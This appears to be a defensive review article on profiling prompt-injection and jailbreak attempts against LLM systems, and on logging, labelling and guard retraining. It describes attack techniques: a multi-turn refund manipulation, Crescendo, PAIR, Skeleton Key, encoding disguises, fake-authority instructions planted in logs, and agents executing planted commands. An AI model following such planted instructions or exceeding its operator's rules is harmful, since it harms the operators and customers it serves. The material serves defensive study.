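# Behavioural profiling of attack attempts against LLM systems

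## What profiling attack attempts means and when it helps

Behavioural profiling of attack attempts helps defend systems built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and software agents. The operator records the inputs people use to manipulate the model, learns how such manipulation usually proceeds, and watches live traffic for the same patterns. An ordinary filter checks each message separately, so it can miss attackers who never send a message that would justify blocking. Profiling can detect them by the order of their requests or the way they try again after a refusal.

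For example, an imaginary online shop has a support assistant that handles 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is one continuous sequence of messages and replies between a user and the system. The assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, but its instructions forbid refunds on anything older than thirty days. One evening a customer asks how refunds work. In the second message, the customer asks who can approve an exception to the thirty-day rule, and in the third, what a staff member writes when approving one. In the fourth, the customer mentions training new colleagues and asks for a sample approval. In the fifth, the customer asks for the same sample with a particular order number filled in. In the sixth, the customer asks the assistant to go ahead with the approved refund. The conversation now contains an approval, and the assistant pays the refund.

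A curious buyer might send the first three of these messages, and a supervisor might send the fourth. Even the sixth, read alone, is what a customer with a genuine exception would write. Only the full sequence shows that the assistant wrote the approval itself, at the customer's request.

### Why a model can be talked out of its instructions

A prompt attack is any input meant to make a language model depart from its intended behaviour. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, distinguish two overlapping families. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions that an application or a user has given. *SoK* represents everything the model reads as a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$: the system prompt $s$, which holds the application's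 standing instructions; the user's message $u$; and data $d$, such as a web page or the result of a database lookup. A prompt injection is direct if the attack text is in $u$ and indirect if it is in $d$.

The refund session is a direct injection because it defeats the shop's rule without bypassing the model's safety training. In an indirect injection, a supplier might hide a sentence in a product page that tells any assistant reading it to promote a rival's voucher. The customer whose question leads the assistant to that page has done nothing wrong.

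Both kinds exploit the way a model takes in text. David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine can keep commands apart from the values it stores, so a value never runs as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It takes in one stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats that line as an instruction.

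Developers do train models to rank their sources. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, an operator's instructions outrank a user's message, and retrieved documents carry no authority. But this ranking is a trained tendency that nothing strictly enforces. Vendors also disagree on how much authority a model's own earlier replies should have, and the customer in the refund session planted the approval in one of those replies.

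David C warns against block-lists of phrases because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around $10^{250}$ possible 50-token inputs. Their survey also reports that only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public injection competitions worked. If real attackers fail at a similar rate, a defender who records failed attempts can learn from them before an attack succeeds. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal its early stages.

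### One message or the whole sequence

Subtle manipulation is a prompt attack in which no single message carries enough evidence to justify a flag. One form is the decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the condition formally. For a harmful goal $h$ and requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$,

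$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

which is to say that the requests together suffice for the goal and none of them does alone. Another form works by escalation. In Crescendo, one of the attacks that *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) summarises, the attacker moves through innocuous requests and reaches the harmful content only after the conversation has built up enough shared context. The refund session is of this type.

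Stateless detection judges each input alone, while stateful detection also considers what came before it. Operators often use a guard model for either approach, which is a separate classifier that judges the main model's inputs or outputs. Pramod and colleagues compared the two approaches on decomposition attacks against a simulated AI agent. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful runs. The same model caught 96% when it read the full conversation, and each version flagged at most 10% of harmless runs. A single model wrote all the test conversations, so the gap may differ on real traffic.

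Combining evidence across messages helps only if the detector finds some in individual messages, because no way of adding up scores of zero will produce an alarm. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, built a stateful detector that searches each message for suspicious phrases and combines the results over a conversation. It caught nothing in two collections of attacks phrased in innocuous language.

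### Three kinds of profile

Defenders use the word "profile" for three different records. One is a technique profile, a learned description of how a kind of attack looks, which the defender uses to recognise its variants. Once the shop has logged the refund session, it can look for other customers who get the assistant to draft an approval and then cite it, including those who want a voucher instead of a refund. *Rapid Response* (2024) tests defences against jailbreak strategies that the defender has already observed and against unseen variants of them. Neither test covers techniques unrelated to anything in the log.

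An actor profile is a running record of the suspicious behaviour of one session, account or group of accounts. It is good at detecting persistence. For example, a customer who is refused four times in an hour and returns each time with a new pretext stands out, whatever the pretexts are. The record starts empty, so it does not help against a newcomer whose first message works. In an indirect injection, it also implicates the wrong person, because the suspicious text arrives in the session of the customer being exploited.

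A baseline describes normal use so that the defender can measure departures from it. Of the three, it has the best chance of catching a technique nobody has seen before. It might flag the refund session if customers hardly ever request a sample approval. But many unusual users are legitimate. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026), a study of a university support service, found that the median user sent 2 queries and the busiest sent 36, while the most active tenth accounted for about a third of all traffic. A baseline built on volume would flag those heavy users first. It would also miss an attacker who stayed within the ordinary range.

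### From network intrusions to repeated images

Technique profiles and baselines both have close precedents in network security. A signature-based intrusion detector compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, so it misses new ones. An anomaly-based detector learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it, including harmless ones. For attacks that unfold in stages, the detector in *DeepChronos* (2026) stores weak early signs, such as network reconnaissance, as evidence and alerts only when several phases of an attack appear in a consistent order. Its design assumes that the attacker does not adapt by delaying, reordering or skipping phases.

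Machine-learning researchers came to stateful detection through image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier has to find the alteration by trial and error, submitting one near-copy of the image after another and watching the labels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to catch the search and leave the individual image alone. Their detector keeps each account's past queries. It passes every new image $x$ through an encoder $E$, a neural network that maps similar-looking images to nearby points, and computes the mean distance to the $k$ nearest earlier queries $x_i$:

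$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2 .$$

With $k = 50$, a mean distance below the threshold means the account has been submitting variations of one image. The threshold was set so that ordinary images, streamed in random order, would fall below it 0.1% of the time.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against this defence, but both were detected repeatedly. One needed about 14,700 queries on average and triggered 288 detections; the other needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. Chen and colleagues measured the attacker's expense in accounts, assuming that the operator closes an account at each detection and that opening a new one costs something. They also acknowledged that every history-based defence misses an attacker who works out the adversarial image on a different model and submits only the final version, because there are no earlier queries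 to detect.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the encoder with hashes, short codes computed from pieces of the image. It first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes vanish. It then slides a window along the image, hashes the contents at each position and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. It flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 match any stored fingerprint, from any account. False positives stayed under 0.1%. Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested after two to seven queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries.

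*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a common template for stateful defences, which combine a classifier with a method of extracting features from each query, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the graph of links among all queries instead of comparing each query only with its nearest match, partly because attackers had learned to keep each query just outside the threshold.

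### What changes when the queries are text

Blacklight depends on harmless images rarely resembling one another, and Li and colleagues left language to future work. Customers' questions often resemble one another. *GPT Semantic Cache* (Regmi and Pun, 2024) uses this similarity to save money by reusing old answers. Of 500 test questions about orders and shipping, 344 (68.8%) were similar enough to a stored question to reuse its answer. A shop that applied Blacklight's rule to text at that level of similarity would flag about two in three customers asking about orders and shipping.

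Regmi and Pun constructed their test questions, which may exaggerate the overlap, but records of real use also show it. In the support service that *What Students Actually Ask* describes, 114 stored entries covered 871 of 4,093 queries. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) analyses a stream of web searches in which 70% of queries had a paraphrase elsewhere in the stream. Keeping a separate history for each account, as Chen and colleagues did, would remove many of these collisions. But a customer who asks the same question three ways because the assistant misunderstood would still look a lot like an attacker retrying.

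Rewording also makes related attack attempts hard to match by their text. An attacker on an image classifier has to end up close to the original picture, which makes near-copies unavoidable, but someone attacking an LLM can change the topic and nearly every word while using the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis point out that standard text encoders place messages by meaning, which may not match how an attack works. When they instructed an encoder to represent how each attack was built, the agreement between its groupings and their taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. This result gives some support to technique profiles, but many variants still ended up in the wrong group.

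Text attacks are also short. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak against another, succeeds in about twenty queries. A detector that needs fifty earlier queries before it can raise an alarm would be too late. Text detectors can therefore keep the general plan of the image work, which is to store queries and look for the search behind them, but they need new features and thresholds.

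### Counting errors and measuring earliness

Suppose 200 of the shop's 100,000 daily sessions are attacks, and a detector flags 160 of them along with 499 of the 99,800 legitimate sessions. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it flags, is 160/200, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate sessions that it flags, is 499/99,800, or 0.5%. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, is 160/659, or about 24%, because legitimate sessions far outnumber attacks.

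Published precision figures depend on the share of attacks in the test data. Corll's method flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, for a recall of 90.8%, a false-positive rate of 1.2% and a precision of 81.5%. More than 5% of the conversations in that test were attacks, far above the share assumed for the shop, and most of the attacks were synthetic.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. If 30 of the shop's 200 attack sessions would end in a forbidden refund without the detector and 12 still do with it, the rate falls from 15% to 6%. The rate depends on both the alarms and what the operator does about them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, the attacks set off hundreds of detections, but the success rate stayed at 100%.

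Many detectors produce a score and let the operator set the threshold. For these, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack session scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every attack session scores higher than every legitimate one.

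None of these measures shows when the alarm came, so the tester also counts the messages between the alarm and the first success. The attack in the refund session succeeds at message six, so an alarm at message four has a lead of two. An alarm at message six has a lead of zero and helps only if the system holds back its reply until the check is done. In *CivicShield* (2026), a study of chatbots for government services, the detector flagged Crescendo attacks at turn 4.8 on average. The harmful request came between turns 9 and 12, which typically left at least four turns.

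Earlier warning is not always better. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only when its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. The monitor that caught 96% of decomposition attacks, with an AUC of 0.96, first flagged within that window in only 17% of them, mostly because it flagged too soon, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats early warning as a trade-off between lead time and false alarms, and notes that an alarm before the attacker has injected anything would be a guess. If a shop set its alarm to go off at the second of the six messages, it would have to stop everyone who asks who can approve an exception.

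## Recording and labelling attack attempts

Suppose the shop's accounts team notices the forbidden refund a week later and asks how it happened. The payment system records only an amount, an order number and a time. Without the assistant's replies, the customer's messages are six polite requests. An investigator needs those replies to see that the assistant drafted the approval itself, and the tool call that followed to confirm that the draft led to the payment. If the operator did not store these at the time, nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

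### What the log has to hold

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence an operator should keep for each of fourteen kinds of threat. It is a position paper and reports no detection rates, but its list is a practical starting point because it covers each route by which text reaches the model. For text that a user types, the operator keeps the raw prompt. For a retrieved document, the operator keeps its address, search rank, source and age, along with a hash of the passage, which changes if someone edits the text. For a tool result, the operator records its structure, so that a long sentence in a field meant for "yes" or "no" stands out, and its position in the final prompt, because models tend to follow instructions near the end. If the assistant has a lasting memory, the operator logs who wrote each entry and which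 entries the model used for each reply.

The log should store the text before any cleaning. Some attackers put invisible characters inside words to get past keyword filters, and Zhang and colleagues detect this by comparing the raw input with a normalised copy. An operator who stores only the normalised copy loses that evidence.

The operator also needs the prompt as the model received it. Microsoft's March playbook on prompt abuse (Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of a finance analyst who follows a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise the page. An attacker has added an instruction to the end of the link, after the # sign. Browsers never send that part of a link to the website, so the site's logs look normal, and the analyst has typed nothing unsafe. But the summariser copies the whole link into its prompt and produces a slanted summary. The playbook tells investigators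 to correlate the AI tool's activity with external links and file access. It recommends Microsoft's own products throughout and gives no detection rates.

Another playbook, which Microsoft (2026) published in June, starts from metadata. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and through which service. They then look at what the system accessed, and consider alerts such as a suspected injection only after that. For software agents, they also check what data each agent had permission to use and whether it used that permission as expected. In the refund case, metadata would quickly narrow the search to one account and one order, but the investigator would still have to read the conversation to find the planted approval.

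| What to record | In the refund session | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| User's input, uncleaned | The six requests | Learning technique profiles |
| Retrieved content and its source | None | Tracing indirect injections |
| Model's reply | The drafted approval | Scoring the conversation |
| Refusals and blocks, and which component made them | None | Counting retries, setting thresholds |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The refund and its order number | Watching agents, confirming success |
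| Time of each event | Six messages in one evening | Ordering events, measuring lead time |
| Session and account identifiers | One customer, one session | Linking attempts |
| Versions of the model, instructions and defences | The thirty-day rule as then worded | Testing whether a change helped |

### Where labelled attempts come from

A log becomes useful for training and testing once someone has labelled which entries are attacks. An operator's own traffic has the right mix of customers and attackers, but attacks are scarce. If 200 of 100,000 sessions were attacks, a reviewer reading sessions at random would find one attack in every 500 on average. Reviewing only the sessions that an existing filter flags would be much faster, but every attack the filter missed would be labelled as legitimate use, and a detector trained on that data would learn to miss it too.

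Red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf, avoid this problem because their aim is known. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled people are expensive and that automated red teams tend to produce less varied attacks. It adds that published collections of attacks are cheap, but model providers already block many of them.

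Public games can attract many attackers at once. In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera has run since May 2023, a chatbot holds a secret password and the player tries to extract it. Entering the correct password opens the next level. More than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and guesses.

Pfister and colleagues ran a modified version of the game from 1 October to 7 November 2024 to collect their research dataset. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level. The first level had no defence, and the second had a one-line instruction to keep the password secret. The next three levels each had a different protection. One blocked messages and replies containing certain words, another used a second model call to check the exchange, and a third used a long, detailed instruction. The last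 level combined all three protections.

The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three versions of the chatbot: a general assistant, a summariser or a bot restricted to talking about wizards. It also shuffled the order of the three middle levels. Without random assignment, better players might have gathered at particular defences, making it impossible to tell whether a low success rate came from a strong defence or weak attackers. Only players who had beaten the second level reached the shuffled levels, so comparisons between those levels apply to that more capable group. In the general version, 24.4% of players solved all three middle levels and 0.7% solved the last level.

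A password game leaves out much of what a shop's defender faces. Every player is an attacker, so the data contain no normal use to serve as a baseline. All players want the password, and they know at once whether they have it. They have no account to lose and no reason to hide, so the game is a poor source of patient, inconspicuous attacks. The summariser version imitates an indirect injection, but the player still types the hostile text and no innocent user is involved. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that password extraction is a narrow task and that conclusions about other applications need broader data.

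To measure false alarms, Pfister and colleagues had to add legitimate prompts from elsewhere. They used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and wrote another 60 that were innocent but resembled attacks, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly refused 2.2% of the ordinary prompts and 32.2% of the borderline ones. A defender who uses attacks collected from a game therefore still needs legitimate conversations from the system that the detector will protect. Pfister and colleagues also used these data to test blocking a session after repeated flags.

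### Labelling by outcome and by intent

Attack attempts can be labelled by outcome (whether the attack reached its goal) or by intent (whether the sender was attempting an attack). The Gandalf game produces outcome labels automatically, because a player who enters the right password has succeeded. Success is hard to verify in other settings, so most evaluations use intent labels. Pfister and colleagues argue that this makes defences look better than they are. Intent labels credit a defence for catching blatant attempts that would have failed anyway, and may leave out subtle attempts that work.

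But labelling by outcome can mark an innocent person as an attacker. On the undefended level, GPT-3.5 openly revealed the password in reply to 3.9% of the legitimate test prompts. One of these prompts simply stated how values are arranged in a binary tree, and the model thanked the user and added a reminder of the secret password. Similarly, in the shop, a customer might ask twice about a late return and the assistant might mistakenly give them a forbidden refund.

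Outcome labels also depend on how well the operator defines success. For about three weeks of the Gandalf experiment, a bug added a wrong password to one level's instructions, alongside the real one. A player who extracted only the wrong password would have appeared to fail, even though they had got past the defence. Pfister and colleagues think the effect on difficulty was small but did not investigate it.

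Storing both an intent label and an outcome label avoids having to choose between them. The intent label determines which inputs count as attempts, and the outcome label records which attempts worked, so failed attempts stay in the log as early warnings. For subtle manipulation, a reviewer may be able to judge intent only for the whole session. Marking all six messages of the refund session as attacks would train a detector to treat questions about how refunds work as attacks.

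### Who may read the attack log

Attack logs help defenders repair their systems, but they also let readers copy successful prompt attacks, which are ordinary text. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured both effects in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players defend virtual bank accounts and rob one another. A player protects an account with an access code and written instructions to a language model. An attacker submits text, and the attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted". Each account has an attack history with the full text of every attack against it, the model's reply, the result and the money lost.

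The data contain 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran against their own defences or in a practice area.

Simply counting how many victims later used an attack would be misleading. Active players receive more attacks and also launch more, and a popular attack might reach them by some other route. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared texts for the same player at the same moment. Each time a player first received a particular attack, they drew up to five other attacks from the previous 24 hours. Other players had sent these to targets with the same model and a similar balance. The player had never used any of the five and did not receive them in the following two weeks. The researchers then checked which texts the player used against someone else within seven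 days. Their regression was

$$Y_{ej} = \beta\,\text{Received}_{ej} + \gamma \log(1+\text{Popularity}_{ej}) + \alpha_e + \delta_j + \varepsilon_{ej},$$

where $Y_{ej}$ is 1 if the player in event $e$ reused text $j$ and 0 otherwise, and popularity is the number of players who had used the text in the previous day. The term $\alpha_e$ absorbs everything about that player at that moment, including how active the player was. The term $\delta_j$ absorbs whatever makes a text attractive to everyone. What remains in $\beta$ is the extra chance of use associated with having received the text.

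Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. Across four versions of the regression, receiving a successful attack was associated with an increase of 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points in the reuse rate. Players reused only 0.72% of the attacks that had failed against them. In near-misses, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued, so the game scored a failure. Players reused only 1.0% of these attacks, even though a coder who did not know the purpose of the study read most of the replies as granting access.

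The game did not assign attacks to players at random, so these figures show only an association. It also did not record whether a player opened the attack history, and players may have exchanged attacks outside the game. However, victims used the same attacker's other texts, which they had never received, no more often than the matched texts. This counts against the idea that victims simply picked up their attackers' methods through outside contact.

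The log also helped owners repair their defences. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of breaches, but in 78% of those cases they changed the defence within that week. To test whether the changes worked, the researchers grouped near-identical attack texts into families and tracked the success rate of the family that had caused each breach. After the change, that rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the victim than against other defenders over the same periods (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). This estimate comes from only 203 breaches, because the comparison needs attacks on both the victim and other defenders, before and after the change.

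Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 percentage points. Only six players made their first attack with a text they had received. Even so, 23.2% of the successful hijacks studied, meaning attacks that made the model grant access directly, used a text that the attacker had received before first using it.

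The 10% reuse rate is little evidence of how a shop's security staff would behave, because they have no prize to win by attacking other shops. The risk of copying is more relevant to a public database of incidents, or to a company that hosts assistants for many businesses and shows each one the attacks against it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that such services describe the technique and the instruction it defeated but withhold the full text, or release the text only after a repair. A service could also let customers test a revised defence against the attack without exporting the attack. Nobody has yet tested whether these restrictions reduce copying without slowing repair, and a good description may be enough to teach the technique. The results suggest guarding successful attacks more closely than failed ones.

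### Attacks carried by the log itself

Operators with too many sessions to read may ask a language model to summarise or label them. That model reads text written by attackers, which may include instructions addressed to it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* using network security logs. Outsiders control some fields in these logs, such as the web address they request or the username they try. Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 synthetic log entries for each test condition, 120 of them malicious, and added an instruction to each malicious entry. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

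Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. When the text falsely claimed the authority of a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries as harmless. Marking each field as untrusted data cut this to 15%. Summaries were more vulnerable than classifications. When the added text imitated the log's formatting, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or accepted the planted conclusion. Almost none of these summaries contained an explicit verdict of "benign", so a check for that word would have missed nearly every failure. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest defence, which restricted the model to fixed answers. The experiment used one older model, and newer ones may do better or worse.

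The consequences are more serious if the model can act. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to debug cloud systems with tools that appeared to run commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing took effect. Shah planted instructions in 32 log entries and ran each five times per model. The models issued the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of runs. Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything reduced the rate to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for all the others. Although Sonnet never issued the planted command word for word under the original instructions, it issued other risky commands in 19.4% of those runs.

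Commercial filters offered little protection. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts without the log formatting. Shah's agents could submit any command, so agents with tighter permissions should be harder to exploit.

Neither experiment used chat logs, but a log of prompt attacks is mostly text written to manipulate a language model. The model that labels it should therefore have no tools except for reading. Pandey and Bhujang would also require the model to cite the fields that support any "harmless" label, and people to review important decisions. For profiling, an operator could have people re-label a random sample of the sessions marked harmless. Otherwise, an attacker who tricks the labelling model into marking an attack harmless also corrupts the next detector's training data.

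### Personal data, retention and access

Most conversations in a shop's log belong to customers who have done nothing wrong, and removing their personal details takes more than one automatic pass. Before releasing the Gandalf data, Pfister and colleagues scanned the prompts for email and postal addresses, phone numbers, payment card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and internet addresses. The scanner flagged about 700 prompts. A language model narrowed these to 78, which the researchers read by hand. Only 33 contained real personal data, mostly email addresses, and the researchers removed them. They did not scan for names, because players often invented characters and no scanner could separate fictional people from real ones.

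Personal details are harder to remove from a support log, because customers routinely give their names, addresses and order numbers, and some of those details are also evidence. The order number in the refund session connects the fifth message to the payment, and internet addresses may help connect several accounts to one attacker. The operator can replace each such detail with a code, using the same code every time the detail appears, and keep the key separately. Analysts can then follow a pattern without learning whose it is, although other details in the free text may still identify someone.

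Microsoft's two posts on investigating AI activity give no retention period, so the operator has to choose one based on how the log will be used. Scoring a live conversation needs only the current session, while linking accounts may need weeks of history. In Tensor Trust, 81% of the reuse of successful attacks within two weeks happened on the first day, so even a short record would catch most quick copying, though it would be less effective against someone who deliberately waits. The operator could reasonably delete the text of unflagged sessions early and keep confirmed attempts for longer, along with a random sample of cleaned legitimate sessions for measuring false alarms. Hashes of known attacks let the operator recognise exact copies after deleting the conversation, but not reworded versions.

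Analysts can access records in the order set out in Microsoft's June playbook, starting with times, codes and tool calls and opening a conversation only when these give them a reason to. This works less well where the system cannot tie activity to a named user, a problem raised in TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The article also notes that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, encourages organisations to record and analyse AI incidents partly so that they can share what they learn. For the refund session, the shop could tell other shops that a customer had the assistant draft an approval and then cited it as genuine. Those shops could look for the pattern in their own logs without receiving the customer's name, the order number or the original messages.

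## Turning a few observed attacks into a detector

Suppose the shop has traced the forbidden refund and labelled the whole session as an attack. It now needs a technique profile that detects the same trick when it is worded differently, but it has only one example to learn from.

A ready-made guard model may not recognise a disguised attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) disguised the same 100 harmful requests in three ways and tested them on LlamaGuard-8B, one of Meta's guard models. The model caught 50% of the requests when they were wrapped in a role-play template, 20% when they were hidden in program code and 12% when they were written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits.

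*Rapid Response* introduced a way to adapt a guard quickly to new attacks. The defender observes a successful attack, has a language model write many similar ones, and uses them to train or configure the guard. *Rapid Response* calls the writing step jailbreak proliferation.

### From one logged session to a working guard

An operator with many logged attempts may first want to know which of them use the same technique. *Rapid Response* avoids this step by showing the generating model one observed attack at a time. But grouping can reveal that scattered messages belong to something new. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor does this for a guard that it keeps retraining in production. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system measures how far each conversation $x$ lies from the guard's training data:

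$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x_i))\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is an embedding model, a text encoder that places texts with similar meanings close together, and $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the ten nearest training examples. The threshold is the score that only 1% of the training examples exceed. The system clusters the conversations that score above the threshold and sends a cluster to human analysts once it has at least 30 members. The analysts decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

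This score would probably miss the refund session, because it is a single conversation about an ordinary topic for a shop. For a new jailbreak technique, Sangfor's analysts gather at least 30 examples from customers, red teams, research papers and security forums, and describe the technique in words.

The next step is to generate variants. *Rapid Response* gives a model an observed attack and a different harmful goal. The model summarises the attack's strategy, then writes a new attack that applies it to the new goal. For the refund session, the summary might be "get the assistant to draft an approval, then cite the draft as genuine", and the new goals might be a voucher or a free replacement. Because the trick takes several messages, each generated example has to be a whole conversation.

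Ming and colleagues instead generate variants by using a model to extract rewriting rules from the examples. One such rule is to use the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese, which some attackers use to disguise requests. The system then applies these rules to a stock of plain, labelled requests covering ten kinds of harm. Each rewritten request keeps its label, so the guard receives labelled examples of the disguise for all ten kinds.

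Generated examples need checking. When the model in *Rapid Response* had to write an attack asking for bomb-making instructions, one result was a request for help building a household warning device for a community emergency plan. If the defender labels that text as an attack, the guard may learn to block requests about emergency planning. Sangfor's system checks every label and returns the faulty examples to the generator.

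The training data also needs legitimate prompts, or the guard could learn to block everyone who mentions an approval. Ming and colleagues apply the same rewriting rules to harmless requests, which teaches the guard that classical Chinese alone is not a sign of an attack. They also require 20–30% of the harmless examples for a new technique to be near-misses that resemble attacks. The shop's near-misses would include a supervisor who asks for a sample approval and then leaves, and a customer who quotes an approval that a staff member actually wrote. That customer's final message might match the attacker's word for word, so the guard also needs information about who wrote the approval.

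After training the guard, the defender calibrates it. *Rapid Response* moves the blocking threshold until the system refuses harmless prompts as often as it did before training. Without this adjustment, a guard could seem to have learned an attack technique when it was only blocking more prompts of every kind. The adjustment uses the training data, so the refusal rate on new traffic may still change.

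Deployment can take longer than training. Anthropic says in a 2025 report on its safeguards that building a new classifier this way takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours. Putting it into production can add days. A full round at Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

### Learning from one example of each strategy

*Rapid Response* tested the approach on six jailbreak strategies. For each one, the researchers prepared a modified version and withheld it from the defence, to imitate attackers who alter a technique after a defender blocks it.

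| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model rewrites a request until the target complies | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program that the target has to complete | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the target to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
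| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Escalates gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages in Base64 or with digits in place of letters |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with shifted letters or character codes | Uses Morse code |

The researchers attacked GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each behind the guard model Llama Guard 2. They used three separate sets of 100 harmful tasks. One set supplied the observed examples, another tested the same strategies and the third tested the unseen variants. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model made 1,000 attempts to generate further examples of each strategy. The researchers left out many-shot jailbreaking against GPT-4o because it never succeeded there.

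Fine-tuning the guard, which means continuing to train it on new examples, worked best. Fine-tuning on one observed example of each strategy cut the attack success rate, averaged over the targets, by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for the unseen variants.

Much of the guard's effectiveness came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained it only on copies of the observed attacks, 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated examples. The size of the generating model mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered attack success by around 40%, but some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

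Anthropic later tried the approach on attacks written by people. It took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise and split them by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to what an operator faces, because the guard had to handle attacks made after those it was trained on. But both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have reused many of the earlier ideas.

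### What happens to harmless prompts

To measure false alarms, *Rapid Response* used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Every method increased refusals of harmless prompts, with fine-tuning increasing them least, though the researchers considered the increases acceptable. The test probably understates false alarms, because WildChat also supplied the harmless training examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection. They had also filtered out inappropriate content, which would have removed many borderline prompts. The combined Gandalf defence wrongly refused such prompts far more often than ordinary ones.

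Anthropic found a clearer downside on a set of advanced biology questions, which are close to the subject its classifiers guard. The false positive rate on these questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% after the update. Anthropic expects that generating more harmless biology examples would reduce it. The shop should likewise test its new guard on conversations about refunds and exceptions, because the errors that matter would be hard to see in average traffic.

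### The first attack still gets through

*Rapid Response* assumes that the operator can recognise a successful attack after the reply has gone out. That assumption is reasonable when a slower model or a human reviewer can inspect replies later. The experiments used a separate language model to classify each attack as successful or not, so the defence started with correctly identified examples.

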